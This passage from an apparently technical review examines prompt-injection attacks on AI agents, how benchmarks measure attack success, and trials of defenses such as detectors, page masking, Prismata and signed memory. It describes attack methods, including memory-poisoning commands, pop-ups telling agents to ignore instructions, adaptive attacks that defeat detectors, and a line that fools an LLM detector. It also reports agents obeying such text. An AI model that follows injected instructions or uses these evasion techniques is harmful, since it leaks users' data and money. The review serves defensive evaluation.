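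Vendors don't present such repairs as final. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a technical problem you "solve" and move on from.

### What scans and disclosures leave out

Disclosed attacks are mostly successes, because researchers choose a product, work on it until an attack gets through, and publish the result. They rarely report the products they failed to break or the number of attempts they needed. Even so, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days, and the targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Such cases show that an attack is possible but not how often it happens, because a demonstration on a researcher's own account and a theft from a thousand customers would each count as one case.

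Freysa, an AI agent that guarded a cryptocurrency wallet in a public challenge, is an exception. In November 2024, a participant persuaded it to hand over about $47,000, on the 482nd attempt. The loss was real and the number of attempts is known, but the attacker was talking to the agent directly, so the message was certain to reach its context. The contest also ended with the first success, so one in 482 is a poor estimate of success rates elsewhere.

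Scans have nearly the opposite bias. They find text that resembles known attacks and that any crawler can fetch. Khodayari and colleagues describe their totals as a lower bound because their method misses unfamiliar wording, most other languages, text inside images and pages behind a login. A careful attacker could also evade a scan by showing the hostile version of a page only to AI agents. Scans of the public web miss private email and shared documents, the route EchoLeak used. Searching for suspicious instructions also won't find a forged sender or a false account number.

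The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that agents have resisted attacks. When an agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's, the user may see nothing wrong, and a company that does notice an attack has little reason to announce it.

### Why low counts and high success rates can both be right

In laboratory tests, attacks on capable agents have often succeeded at least half the time. The web scans suggest that an ordinary user will seldom meet a working attack. Both findings can be true because they concern different factors of the risk equation, and rough arithmetic shows how large the gap between them can be.

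If an agent opened 100 pages per task, picked at random from those that Khodayari and colleagues scanned, it would open a page with an injection in about one task in 1,240. If it obeyed 3.9% of the time, the average for plain text, it would follow an injection in about one task in 32,000. Even if it obeyed half the time, as agents have in some laboratory tests, the figure would be about one in 2,500, so its user would rarely see this happen despite the agent being dangerously easy to fool.

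Neither figure measures harm. Most of the injections ask for nonsense or for limits on copying the page, so obeying them would usually do no worse than spoil a summary. Agents also mostly follow search results rather than opening pages at random, and attackers can manipulate those results, as the operators of the fake Python site did. The average over the public web is irrelevant to someone whose assistant has just received an email written to attack it. The laboratory rate for a similar attack is a much better guide to that person's risk.

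Most injections on the web are also fixed templates written for no particular model, whereas laboratory attackers revise their text against the agent they are targeting. CAISI's red team raised the success rate against one model from 11% to 81% this way. A 1.6% success rate for crude text is therefore weak evidence of how the same models would respond to an attacker who had refined the text against them.

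That difference may not last. The large scans cover pages from late 2025 and early 2026. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August 2026 criminals were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents. If such tools make practiced attacks easy to launch, more attacks could reach agents and agents could obey a larger share of them. Another count of web pages would measure only part of that change.

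The companies that run agents could measure it much more easily. They could take a list of pages known to contain injections, count the sessions in which an agent opened one, and check what the agent did next. That would supply the two missing counts for real users, at least for known injections.

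## Re-examinations of benchmarks and success rates

Most studies summarize an agent's vulnerability in one attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked runs that count as successes for the attacker. Suppose testers attack two email assistants in 1,000 runs each, and each assistant sends the attacker a file in 31 of those runs. Both have an ASR of 3.1%, even though their logs differ.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
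|---|---|---|
| Attack reached the context | 620 | 1,000 |
| Decision changed | 93 | 31 |
| Action completed | 31 | 31 |
| Decision changed, among runs reached | 15% | 3.1% |
| Action completed, among changed decisions | 33% | 100% |

A's model is about five times as likely as B's to obey an attack it reads. A's overall rate is low only because the assistant often missed the hostile email and failed at two-thirds of the thefts it attempted. If an upgrade let it find every email and complete every action, and it still obeyed 15% of the time, 150 of 1,000 attacks would succeed. A needs a more resistant model, and how urgently depends on why 62 attempts failed. If a mail server rule blocked them, it may be worth extending that rule to cover the 31 that succeeded. If the assistant mistyped the address, a more capable model will probably get it right.

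B's model resists 97% of the attacks, so more training can remove only the remaining 3%. But B has no defense that keeps hostile email out of the model's context or blocks a harmful tool call once the model makes one. A rule against sending files to unknown addresses could stop all 31 thefts. A filter on incoming email would help only if it caught the emails that succeed against the model.

The choice of denominator can also change the ranking. *MetaPI* reports a net ASR over all attacks and an effective ASR that excludes attacks confirmed not to have reached the place where the agent would read them. B scores 3.1% on both measures, while A rises from 3.1% to 5.0%. If only 300 of A's 380 missed attacks could be confirmed from the logs, the other 80 would stay in the denominator and its effective ASR would be 4.4%.

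### Different events under one name

Studies also differ in which event they count as a success. In a June 2026 study of memory poisoning, Dash and colleagues use attack success rate (ASR) to mean how often a malicious instruction is written to memory. AgentDojo and many other benchmarks use it to mean how often the agent carries out the attacker's final action. The last column of the table multiplies Dash and colleagues' ASR by the share of written instructions that influenced a later task.

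| Agent and attack | Written to memory (their ASR) | Influenced a later task, if written | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, direct command to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% |
| OpenClaw, command that waits for the user to agree to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% |
| Hermes, command that waits for the user to agree to something | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Hermes, claim repeated until a summary includes it | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |

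The waiting command's attack success rate (ASR) against OpenClaw is almost four times the direct command's, but their success rates over both steps are nearly equal. Against Hermes, the attack with the highest ASR is not the one that most often changes later behavior. These ASRs measure how often a note is stored, so they are not comparable with AgentDojo's, which measure how often an action is completed.

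Studies that count final actions can still treat near misses differently. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if it achieves the attacker's full goal. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) points out that a transfer to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line therefore counts as a failure, although the user has lost the money. The paper instead counts any harmful call that contains an attacker's identifier, such as an account number or email address. In the cases it could classify, this measure included every success under AgentDojo's criterion as well as the near misses.

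A looser measure can also overcount successful attacks. In one run in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, Gemini 2.5 Flash met a hostile instruction while preparing a database migration. Its next commands used language similar to the instruction's, and a language-model judge classed the run as compromised. A rule-based check found no commit under the attacker's control, no altered credential and no leaked file. The judge may have detected a changed decision, but there is no evidence of an effect, so the run should count towards the rate of changed decisions but not the rate of effects.

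### WASP and the text the task didn't need

WASP, a 2025 benchmark by Evtimov and colleagues, tests browser agents on simulated copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for managing software projects. It combines 21 attacker goals with two user tasks and two styles of attack, for 84 cases. The attacks appear in forum posts and the descriptions of GitLab issues (bug reports or change requests).

The user's tasks are so simple that the agent can complete them without the planted text. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues note in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (July 2026) that an agent can post a comment saying "we are working on it" without reading the issue's description. An agent that does this has not necessarily resisted an attack planted there.

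An agent may still have the hostile text in its context, because many browser agents receive the contents of the whole page. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, gave undefended agents a text version of each page that included what other users had written. Attacks diverted these agents in 14.6% to 29.2% of GitLab cases and 36.1% to 61.1% of Reddit cases, depending on the model. At least for the four models tested, which ranged from GPT-4o to o4-mini and are now old, hostile text could take over a task that did not require it.

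Those figures count an attack as successful if it diverted the agent, even if the agent never achieved the attacker's goal. WASP calls this the intermediate rate and reports it separately from the rate of completed goals. The separation is useful because an agent that is bad at using websites will also be bad at the attacker's task. On Reddit, the agent with o3-mini was diverted most often and completed only 25% of the user's tasks. Kolluri and colleagues report that the hostile instructions often confused the agents, so poor skill at using websites is not the only reason for the 25% figure.

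Nikolić and colleagues found that WASP's original attacks no longer work on recent models, so they rebuilt the GitLab half. The agent now has to read the issue's description and post one comment if it mentions critical data loss and a different one if it doesn't. Issue titles now match the issues' contents, whereas the default title had been "A note from a gentleman thief". They also rewrote the attacks and had a language model revise any that failed, for up to five rounds.

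Against Claude Sonnet 4, the new attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defense, 8% with WASP's own defensive prompt and 0% with a defense that hides untrusted text from the agent. With only 12 attacker goals, these rates correspond to about two successes, one and none. Nikolić and colleagues describe the first two rates as lower bounds because stronger attacks could raise them. The researchers changed the task, the titles and the attack text together, so the results don't show how much requiring the agent to read the description affected the success rates.

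The 17% falls within the GitLab range that Kolluri and colleagues reported, but this agreement is weak evidence because the models, tasks and attacks all differ. The original tasks also make any defense that hides what other users wrote look better than it is, because an agent can upvote a post without being able to read it.

### Incapacity counted as resistance

An agent can have an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% because it failed to do anything. In Wang's tests with PDF files, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both had an ASR of 0%, so a table of success rates alone would make them look equally safe. Haiku read the hostile text but left it out of its summary, whereas GPT-5-mini never opened a file and completed none of the user's tasks. Wang could not tell whether the model or the tool's format was at fault, and rightly excluded GPT-5-mini from the rest of the PDF analysis.

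Such failures are harder to spot when they affect only some runs, such as when an agent uses up its token allowance before it acts. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* excludes these runs from its main analysis and reports their number, but notes that a benchmark would record them as non-compliance.

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by reporting two attack success rates, one for all runs and one for only the runs in which the agent completed the user's task. The benchmark has 155 cases in which the hostile material is in a skill or the files around it, and a script written for each case checks what the agent produced.

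| Agent and model | User's task completed | ASR, all runs | ASR, runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 42.6% | 41.8% | 34.8% (23 of 66) |
| Codex, MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 33.5% | 44.4% (12 of 27) |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 39.4% | 48.4% | 39.3% (24 of 61) |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 15.5% | 24.2% (15 of 62) |

Codex looks safer with MiniMax than with GPT-5.5 across all runs, but less safe across completed tasks alone. The reversal is suggestive, but 12 successes in 27 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 63%.

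The second rate has a more basic problem, because an attack can itself spoil the user's task. In a subset of 60 cases with Codex and GPT-5.4, the agent completed 50.0% of the tasks without an attack and 31.7% with one. It completed the user's task in only eight of the 23 cases where the attack succeeded. Counting only completed tasks leaves out the other 15 successful attacks, even though they also caused harm.

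The rate is a poor estimate of how a more capable agent would respond, but it is better evidence about attacks a user might not notice. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in the study, but 15 of the 24 successful attacks against it left the user's task complete, compared with 22 of 69 against Codex with GPT-5.4. AgentDojo checks more directly whether an agent has the skill to carry out the attacker's task, by giving it that task as an ordinary request.

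Some runs end for reasons unrelated to the model's skill or judgment. When GPT-5.5 worked on cases involving tampered software, the provider's safety filter stopped some runs, and the benchmark recorded these as "no attack observed". GPT-5.5's attack success rate in this category was 11.5%, against 30.8% for GPT-5.4. Jin and colleagues don't give the number of stopped runs, so it is unclear how much of this gap the filter explains. The filter protects users but also stops their work, and a developer who runs the same model without it would lose that protection.

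### What zero successes can show

Test errors can raise an attack's measured success rate as well as lower it. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-examined a 62.8% attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and got 0% after correcting the test software. The paper attributes the old figure largely to faulty scoring and to attacks that the software never delivered. In the corrected test, the model read the hostile text in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed it. It also completed 72% of the ordinary tasks, so the 0% rate was not simply a failure to act.

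It would be wrong to conclude that the model's true rate is zero. If each exposure has a probability *p* of success, and exposures are independent, the probability of no successes in *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After no successes in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For Llama, which had no successes in 41 trials, the limit is 3/41, or about 7%.

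| Result | Rule of three | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 runs: Claude Haiku 4.5 writing for GPT-4o-mini | Not usable | 63% |
| 0 of 41 exposures: Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| 0 of 84 runs: Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Wang's text tests | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| 0 of 120 unattacked runs: *Silent Egress* | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Published limits often differ slightly because researchers use other methods. Wang, for example, gives 56% for the three runs and 4% for the 84.

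Whether an upper limit on a rate is low enough depends on what it is used for. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested whether web pages could make an agent leak data. The agent contacted the attacker's server in none of 120 runs with harmless pages, which the paper reports as a probability of 0.0. The true rate could be as high as 2.5%, but this hardly matters because the agent leaked data in 88% to 89% of attacked runs. A 2.5% limit would be far too high for an assistant that handles 1,000 hostile emails. Keeping the chance of any theft across those emails under 5% requires a risk below 0.005% per email, and testers would need about 60,000 exposures without a successful attack to show that.

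Only runs in which the attack reached the agent can be used to set an upper limit on the probability that it obeys. If assistant A had never obeyed in its 1,000 attacked runs, the right divisor would be 620, the number of runs in which the attack reached it. With GPT-5-mini and the PDF files, no attack reached the agent, so the test sets no limit. The limit is also too low when testers repeat the same few cases, because those runs are not independent. It applies only to attacks like those in the test, and an attacker who studies the agent may do much better, as CAISI's red team did.

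### When the log doesn't show the exposure

Dividing by exposures seems to solve most of these problems, but it requires knowing which runs were exposed. In a November workshop paper, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tried to find out which sources of hostile text most often lead to unsafe actions. They searched each attacked run in ActBench, a public collection of 24,000 agent runs, for the first message that contained the attacker's text.

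| | Responses from online services | Local files, memory and tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked runs | 13,500 | 2,460 |
| Exposure located | 96.7% | 69.3% |
| Unsafe action, all runs | 57.9% | 56.5% |
| Unsafe action, exposure located | 58.5% | 65.8% |
| Unsafe action, exposure not located | 40.0% | 35.4% |

Over all runs, the two kinds of source look about equally dangerous. Among runs where the search found an exposure, local material looks worse by seven percentage points. But more than a third of the local runs where the search found no exposure still ended in an unsafe action, so it probably missed many exposures.

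The missing runs could change the answer. If every run that ended in an unsafe action had been exposed, the true rate per exposure would be between 57.9% and 59.0% for service responses and between 56.5% and 70.4% for local material. Local material may therefore be considerably more dangerous than service responses or slightly less so, and the logs don't contain enough information to determine which.

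The search was also less strict for service responses than for local material. In local material, it accepted only matches with the words the attacker had altered, but in service responses it accepted a match with any part of the altered field, including the original words. Some of the 96.7% may therefore be matches with harmless text.

Service responses carried 84.9% of the attacks that led to unsafe actions, mostly because of how ActBench's designers chose their cases. They also carried the attack in 84.6% of the tasks studied, so the first figure does not show that they are the main danger. Before the results, Pakhomov and Nijkamp had decided to require a located exposure in at least 70% of each group. Local material fell 17 runs short, so they declared the comparison unusable.

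### Rerunning from a frozen state

Finding where an agent encountered an injection doesn't show that the injection caused what followed. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) sets a stricter standard than most studies. Its partly automated judge requires evidence that the agent encountered the injection and that the injection's influence produced the outcome the attacker wanted. A difference from an unattacked run is not enough. But the judge still infers the cause from a finished log, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading such a log can't distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred in the same run.

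In one proposed experiment, researchers stop a run partway, save everything needed to continue it, change only the history the agent sees, and let the agent carry on. Suppose an assistant reads a hostile email at step 5 and sends a spreadsheet to a stranger at step 12. The researchers would restore the moment before step 12 many times, with the same mailbox, files and running programs. Half of the continuations would keep the hostile email in the history, and the other half would replace it with harmless text of the same length. The difference in how often the assistant sends the spreadsheet estimates the effect of having that email in its history.

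Researchers can also keep the words the same and change only their apparent source, to test whether an agent trusts a claim more when it seems to come from its user. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which moving the same wrong claim between the model's own reasoning and a user, tool or memory entry raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points.

The method can miss part of an attack's effect. For example, if the assistant had already added the stranger to its contacts at step 7, that contact would remain after the researchers removed the email from the assistant's history. To measure the whole effect, they would have to restart from before step 5.

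It also depends on the restored state matching the original, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp found is easy to get wrong. They saved 24 states in a simulated environment where tool calls failed at random. A fixed script chose the actions, so no model added randomness. They confirmed that the saved copies were identical and gave each restored process the same random seed as the original run.

Five restored copies of each state always behaved like one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so each copy restarted the sequence and got different tool failures from the original run. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed this error. When the researchers saved the position too, all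 24 states matched the original run.

The final score never changed, because the script retried failed calls until they worked. Nobody yet knows whether such mismatches would alter the behavior of a real agent, and neither of the paper's two measurements applies the full method to an attack. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted commercial model. They could compare four pairs of answers, and none matched. Researchers who use such models can't expect exact replays, so they need to run many continuations with and without the attack.

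### The minimum a report should state

Jin and colleagues ran the same 60 ordinary test cases three times with Codex and GPT-5.4, and attacks succeeded in 25, 25 and 29 of them. Between the first two runs, successes rose from two to six in a group of ten cases involving corrupted or leaked outputs, and fell from four to one in a group involving poisoned knowledge and software dependencies. A single run would have given a reasonable overall success rate but a misleading account of where the agent was weak.

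A study that logs tool calls and results already has most of what readers need to interpret its success rate. It should state at least the following.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Exposures | How many attacked runs put the hostile text in the context, how the researchers established this, and how many runs they could not classify |
| Decision changes | How many runs chose the attacker's action, including failed attempts, and how often the agent chose it without the attack |
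| Effects | How many actions took place, what check confirmed them, and whether partial success counted |
| Utility | The share of user tasks completed with and without attacks, and the number of runs that crashed, timed out or were stopped by a filter |
| Attacker knowledge | What the attacker knew about the model, tools, user's task and defenses, and whether they could revise the attack after a failure |
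| Number of attempts | How many tries each case allowed, and whether the rate is an average per try or the share of cases with at least one success |

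## Trials of defenses that keep attacks out of the context

Some defenses try to stop hostile text before the model processes it, which lowers reach, the first factor of the risk equation. Text that the model never reads can't influence its decision, however well the attacker wrote it. Filtering here also protects every later step, because a removed email can't change a tool call, plant a note in memory or pass through a summary to another agent.

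The main objection to these defenses is that agents are useful because they read what outsiders write. Blocking all outside material would block genuine electricity bills along with forged ones, and a filter that blocked only the forged bills would have to tell them apart even though a false account number looks just like a real one.

| Defense | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Source limits | Before the agent reads anything | Leave out whole sites or kinds of content |
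| Retrieval filter | After a search, before the results enter the prompt | Drops results that look suspicious or lack a verified origin |
| Detector or sanitizer | When a tool returns content | Blocks the item, or cuts out the suspicious passage |
| Page masking | When a page loads | Hides what outsiders wrote, whether or not it is hostile |
| Memory screening | When the system writes a note or reads it back | Rejects notes without a valid origin, or limits their influence |

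According to Nikolić and colleagues, Chrome's agent features limit sources by hiding embedded frames from the model if they come from sites unrelated to the user's task. Retrieval filters have a poorer record, and those Chang and colleagues tried did little against the texts they planted. Most published trials are of detectors.

### What detectors miss

A detector is a model that scores how likely a piece of text is to contain an injection. The defender chooses a threshold and blocks anything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

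Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors in *Confidently Wrong*: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard collection, then kept that threshold for other material, as a company might.

| Detector | Jailbreak prompts missed | Scams and misinformation in documents missed | Output-changing instructions in documents missed | Harmless documents flagged |
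|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 14% | 65% | 69% | 40% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 1% | 22% | 69% | 15% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 8% | 90% | 97% | 3% |

ProtectAI-v2 flagged about 32% of the 210 hostile documents and 40% of the harmless ones. The documents it let through would therefore contain a higher share of attacks than the unfiltered set, whatever the original mix of hostile and harmless documents.

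In a controlled test, ProtectAI-v2 gave harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside an ordinary document. Meaningless padding of the same length did not lower the score, so length was not the cause. Indirect injections nearly always have ordinary text around them, which may explain why the detector misses them.

Biswas also ran the hostile documents through two small open models with no other defense. The attacks that the two larger detectors missed succeeded 38% to 44% of the time, and the attacks they caught succeeded 37% to 46% of the time. (The paper's text gives the lowest figure as 39%.) The detectors therefore blocked successful attacks at roughly the same rate as attacks overall, stopping 32% to 47% of the attacks that would have worked.

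The samples are so small that a difference of ten percentage points could go undetected. Many of the attacks also had harmless goals, such as replacing words with emoji, so the success rates are a poor guide to how often theft from current agents would succeed.

A language model can also serve as the detector, but an attacker can then try to persuade it through the text it checks. When Biswas added a line to tell the detector that the content was safe, the share of attacks that Qwen2.5-7B missed rose from 71% to 81%. The same line lowered the larger Prompt-Guard's miss rate from 56% to 4%, because it made the text look more like an injection.

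### False alarms

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected 38,675 pairs of web pages and tested detectors on 9,175 of them. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection. Most of the injections came from live pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. A vote by three models confirmed injections on 58,036 of the pages collected. This is rare evidence that agents in use encounter injections, but it doesn't show how often the agents followed them.

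The table gives results for pages in HTML. The share of attacks missed is calculated from the published scores.

| Detector | Harmless pages flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.3% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.3% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 89% |

Chen and colleagues trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model, on other pairs from the same collection. This gives it an advantage over the general models, which received only a prompt. Its false alarm rate rose to 7.4% when the same pages were in Markdown, a simpler text format.

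The collection also favors detectors in general, because it lacks injections that neither of its two selection methods recognized. Pages became candidates if the agent's existing classifier had flagged them or if they matched one of 25 text patterns. The classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages, so roughly nine in ten or more of its flags failed the later vote.

Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found an injection on about one page in 124,000. At that frequency, a detector that flags 1.35% of harmless pages would raise about 1,700 false alarms for every real injection. An agent that reads 100 harmless pages would have a 74% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent. These figures may be too high, because the harmless pages in *BrowseSafe++* are copies of pages that had looked suspicious. A false alarm may not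 matter if the defense only cuts out one sentence, but it does if the defense stops the task.

Detectors that check one passage at a time are more likely to flag a harmless page by mistake when the page is long. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined five text detectors and treated a passage as hostile if any of them flagged it. The combination flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and issue reports. With an average of 6.7 such passages per page, it would flag about 15.5% of harmless pages.

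Liu and colleagues also found that detectors rely heavily on explicit instructions to recognize attacks. When malicious passages contained no such instructions, the best detector caught 8% of one kind and none of another. Training detectors on web attacks helped only against attacks of the same kind. For example, one simple detector trained on WASP's attacks caught 90% of those and none of the others.

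A separate detection step can be worthwhile even when the same model does both the detection and the task. Chen and colleagues found that some models recognized an injection when asked to look for one but followed it when carrying out the user's task.

### Attackers who adapt to the defense

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defenses using methods that revised the attack text after each failure. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Earlier that year, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues) bypassed all eight defenses it tested, with a success rate above 50% against each.

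Five of the twelve defenses tried to keep attacks out of the context. Four were standard detectors. The fifth, Data Sentinel, gives a separate model the suspect text, asks it to repeat a secret word, and flags the text if the model fails.

Two more defenses are borderline. *Spotlighting* marks which text to trust and tells the model to give that text more weight. The hostile text still reaches the model, so spotlighting can only affect the decision. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and checks for tool calls that appear in both runs. The attack has already reached the model by then, but MELON can still block the action.

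| Defense | Acts before the model reads the text? | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Yes | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Yes | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Yes | Bypassed in every case |
| Spotlighting | No | Over 95% |
| MELON | No | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |

The other five defenses were Prompt Sandwiching, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which aim to make the model follow the right instructions, and RPO and Circuit Breakers, which mainly target jailbreaks. The rates can't be used to rank the defenses because Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defenses. For example, Data Sentinel's test involved switching a model from one text-classification task to another and did not include an agent.

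Fixed attacks can make a defense look stronger than it is, as the spotlighting result shows. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the prompting defenses in the study. However, people in a public contest found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, and the automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

An attack against the four ordinary detectors succeeded only if its text passed the detector and then changed the model's decision. The high success rates therefore show that the same wording can do both, but they don't separate failures at the detector from failures at the model. PIGuard might have caught all of the remaining 29%, or some might have reached the model without changing its decision.

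In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) used this distinction to guide an automated attacker. The attacker made the injected text less conspicuous when a defense caught or removed it, and more forceful when the model read it but ignored it. This method got past many current defenses. But more forceful text is also more conspicuous, so a detector and a resistant model together leave the attacker fewer options than either does alone.

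### Does partial filtering still help?

The attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* had large computing budgets and saw the detector's score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defenses could be broken but did not measure how hard it was. A stranger who emails a company's assistant will usually see neither the score nor the result. This lack of feedback protects the company less when its detector is public, because the attacker can practice on a copy.

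Defenders can argue that a filter is worth having if it makes attacks take more effort. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks, and most of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were crude, repeated templates. An attacker limited to a few attempts may also give up or be noticed before finding text that works.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) shows how much extra attempts can help an attacker. The most resistant model in the study, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times and 66% at the full budget. The experiment measured the model's own resistance, so it supports the general argument about attacker effort but doesn't show how much a filter adds.

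*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining detectors that work in different ways, because a malicious text then has to evade all of them. The evidence for this is mixed. Nasr and colleagues combined several detectors and still got attacks past them. In *WAInjectBench*, the five text detectors together caught 30.8% of malicious passages, barely more than the best single detector's 27.7%. Adding detectors helps little if they all miss the same attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* also suggests using the text's origin, which is a better idea because an attacker can't change the origin by rewording the text.

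Removing only the suspicious passage can keep the model more useful than rejecting the whole document. *MINE* (2026) tests a method that does this against an attacker who knew how it worked and put hostile text in two places. On a question-answering test, the attack succeeded 4.8% of the time and the model answered 85.5% of questions correctly. Two other defenses also kept attack success low, but they discarded the document, and the model answered less than 10% of questions correctly. With longer documents, attacks on *MINE* succeeded 23.2% of the time. The test used a single attack design and no tools, so an independent attempt to break the method would be more informative.

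### Masking everything outsiders wrote

Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), from Nikolić and colleagues, hides all untrusted text from the agent, so it doesn't need to recognize attacks. The agent sees placeholders instead of reviews, comments and other outside material. To use hidden text, it sends a question to a second, quarantined model, which reads the text and can answer only with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list.

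The guarantee holds even if the attacker completely controls the quarantined model. No free text passes back to the agent, so the attacker can't give it a new instruction. The guarantee assumes that the site's owner is honest and that every untrusted element on the page has the correct label.

The 0% success rate of the rebuilt WASP attacks against UCM therefore follows from UCM's design. When the researchers deliberately labeled the issue description as trusted, the rate rose to 6%. The test had too few attacker goals to distinguish that from the 8% rate against an agent with only a defensive prompt.

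With masking, agents completed about as many tasks on ten purpose-built websites as without it, but the cost per task rose by 5% to 84%. On GitLab, four of the 41 kinds of task needed free text from a hidden element, such as a contributor's name. UCM could complete these only if the user approved the text first, which moves part of the security decision to the user.

Labeling is the larger practical obstacle. The researchers needed 15 to 30 handwritten labeling rules per site. They also had a model infer the rules from the page's structure, with all text removed. These inferred rules missed none of the groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. Since the guarantee requires every label to be correct, automatic labels like these reduce the risk but don't ensure safety.

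False values can also get through. In one example, the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project. The agent can't read the project names, so it asks the quarantined model whether each is the right one. An attacker who makes the quarantined model falsely answer "yes" can make the agent share the wrong project. The forged account number on the electricity bill would get through in the same way, but masking should stop the forged emails that Choi and colleagues studied.

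### Prismata: blocked attacks and failed attacks

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that labels pages automatically while the agent works. A model follows the page's structure from the outermost element inward. When it reaches a heading such as "Reviews", it marks everything beneath it as written by users before reading any of it. Prismata then removes outside content that the task doesn't need and makes the rest read-only. It also disables buttons unrelated to the task, which protects the action rather than the context.

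The main trial tested an agent running GPT-5.4-mini against three kinds of hostile pop-up. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the injected content. Villa and colleagues separately measured how often Prismata neutralized the pop-up by removing it or making it read-only.

| Pop-up attack | Success without Prismata | Success with Prismata | Neutralized by Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|
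| Offers a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 88.4% |
| Pretends the task is complete | 92.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% |
| Tells the agent to ignore its instructions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 95.1% |

The last two columns differ because an agent may ignore a pop-up that Prismata failed to neutralize. Without the separate count, Prismata would get credit for these cases. The last row is puzzling because the agent obeyed every pop-up when it ran without Prismata, but none of the pop-ups that Prismata missed. This may be because the neutralization rate counts individual steps, and a pop-up that stays active for one step is less likely to succeed than one that stays active throughout the task.

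When not under attack, the agent completed 29.9% of its tasks without Prismata and 26.6% with it, a drop of about one-ninth. Under attack, Prismata raised average task completion from 4.5% to 23.0%. Attacks revised over several rounds never succeeded on a set of 20 tasks, a result compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%. On WASP, the undefended agent failed only once in 21 cases, so Prismata's perfect score there adds little evidence that the defense works.

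Villa and colleagues also examined more than 90,000 pieces of untrusted content from real pages to see how often an attacker could influence the labels. They report that about 0.1% were in a position to do so. The figure is low mainly because most of the content had nothing clickable beneath it. Of the 1,086 pieces that did, 94 (8.7%) had no earlier heading or other clue to warn the model, and most of the 94 led only to ordinary links.

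If the user wants the best-reviewed product, Prismata has to leave the reviews readable. A fake review can then influence the purchase even if it contains no request for an action outside the task. Villa and colleagues exclude such attacks from Prismata's scope.

### Screening memory

The first of two memory defenses in *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) attaches a cryptographic signature to every note that enters an agent's memory through the approved route. When the agent searches its memory, the system discards any note without a valid signature. In tests on company policies, this lowered the success rate of attacks that insert notes directly into the database from 93–100% to 0%, and left the share of ordinary questions answered correctly at 90%.

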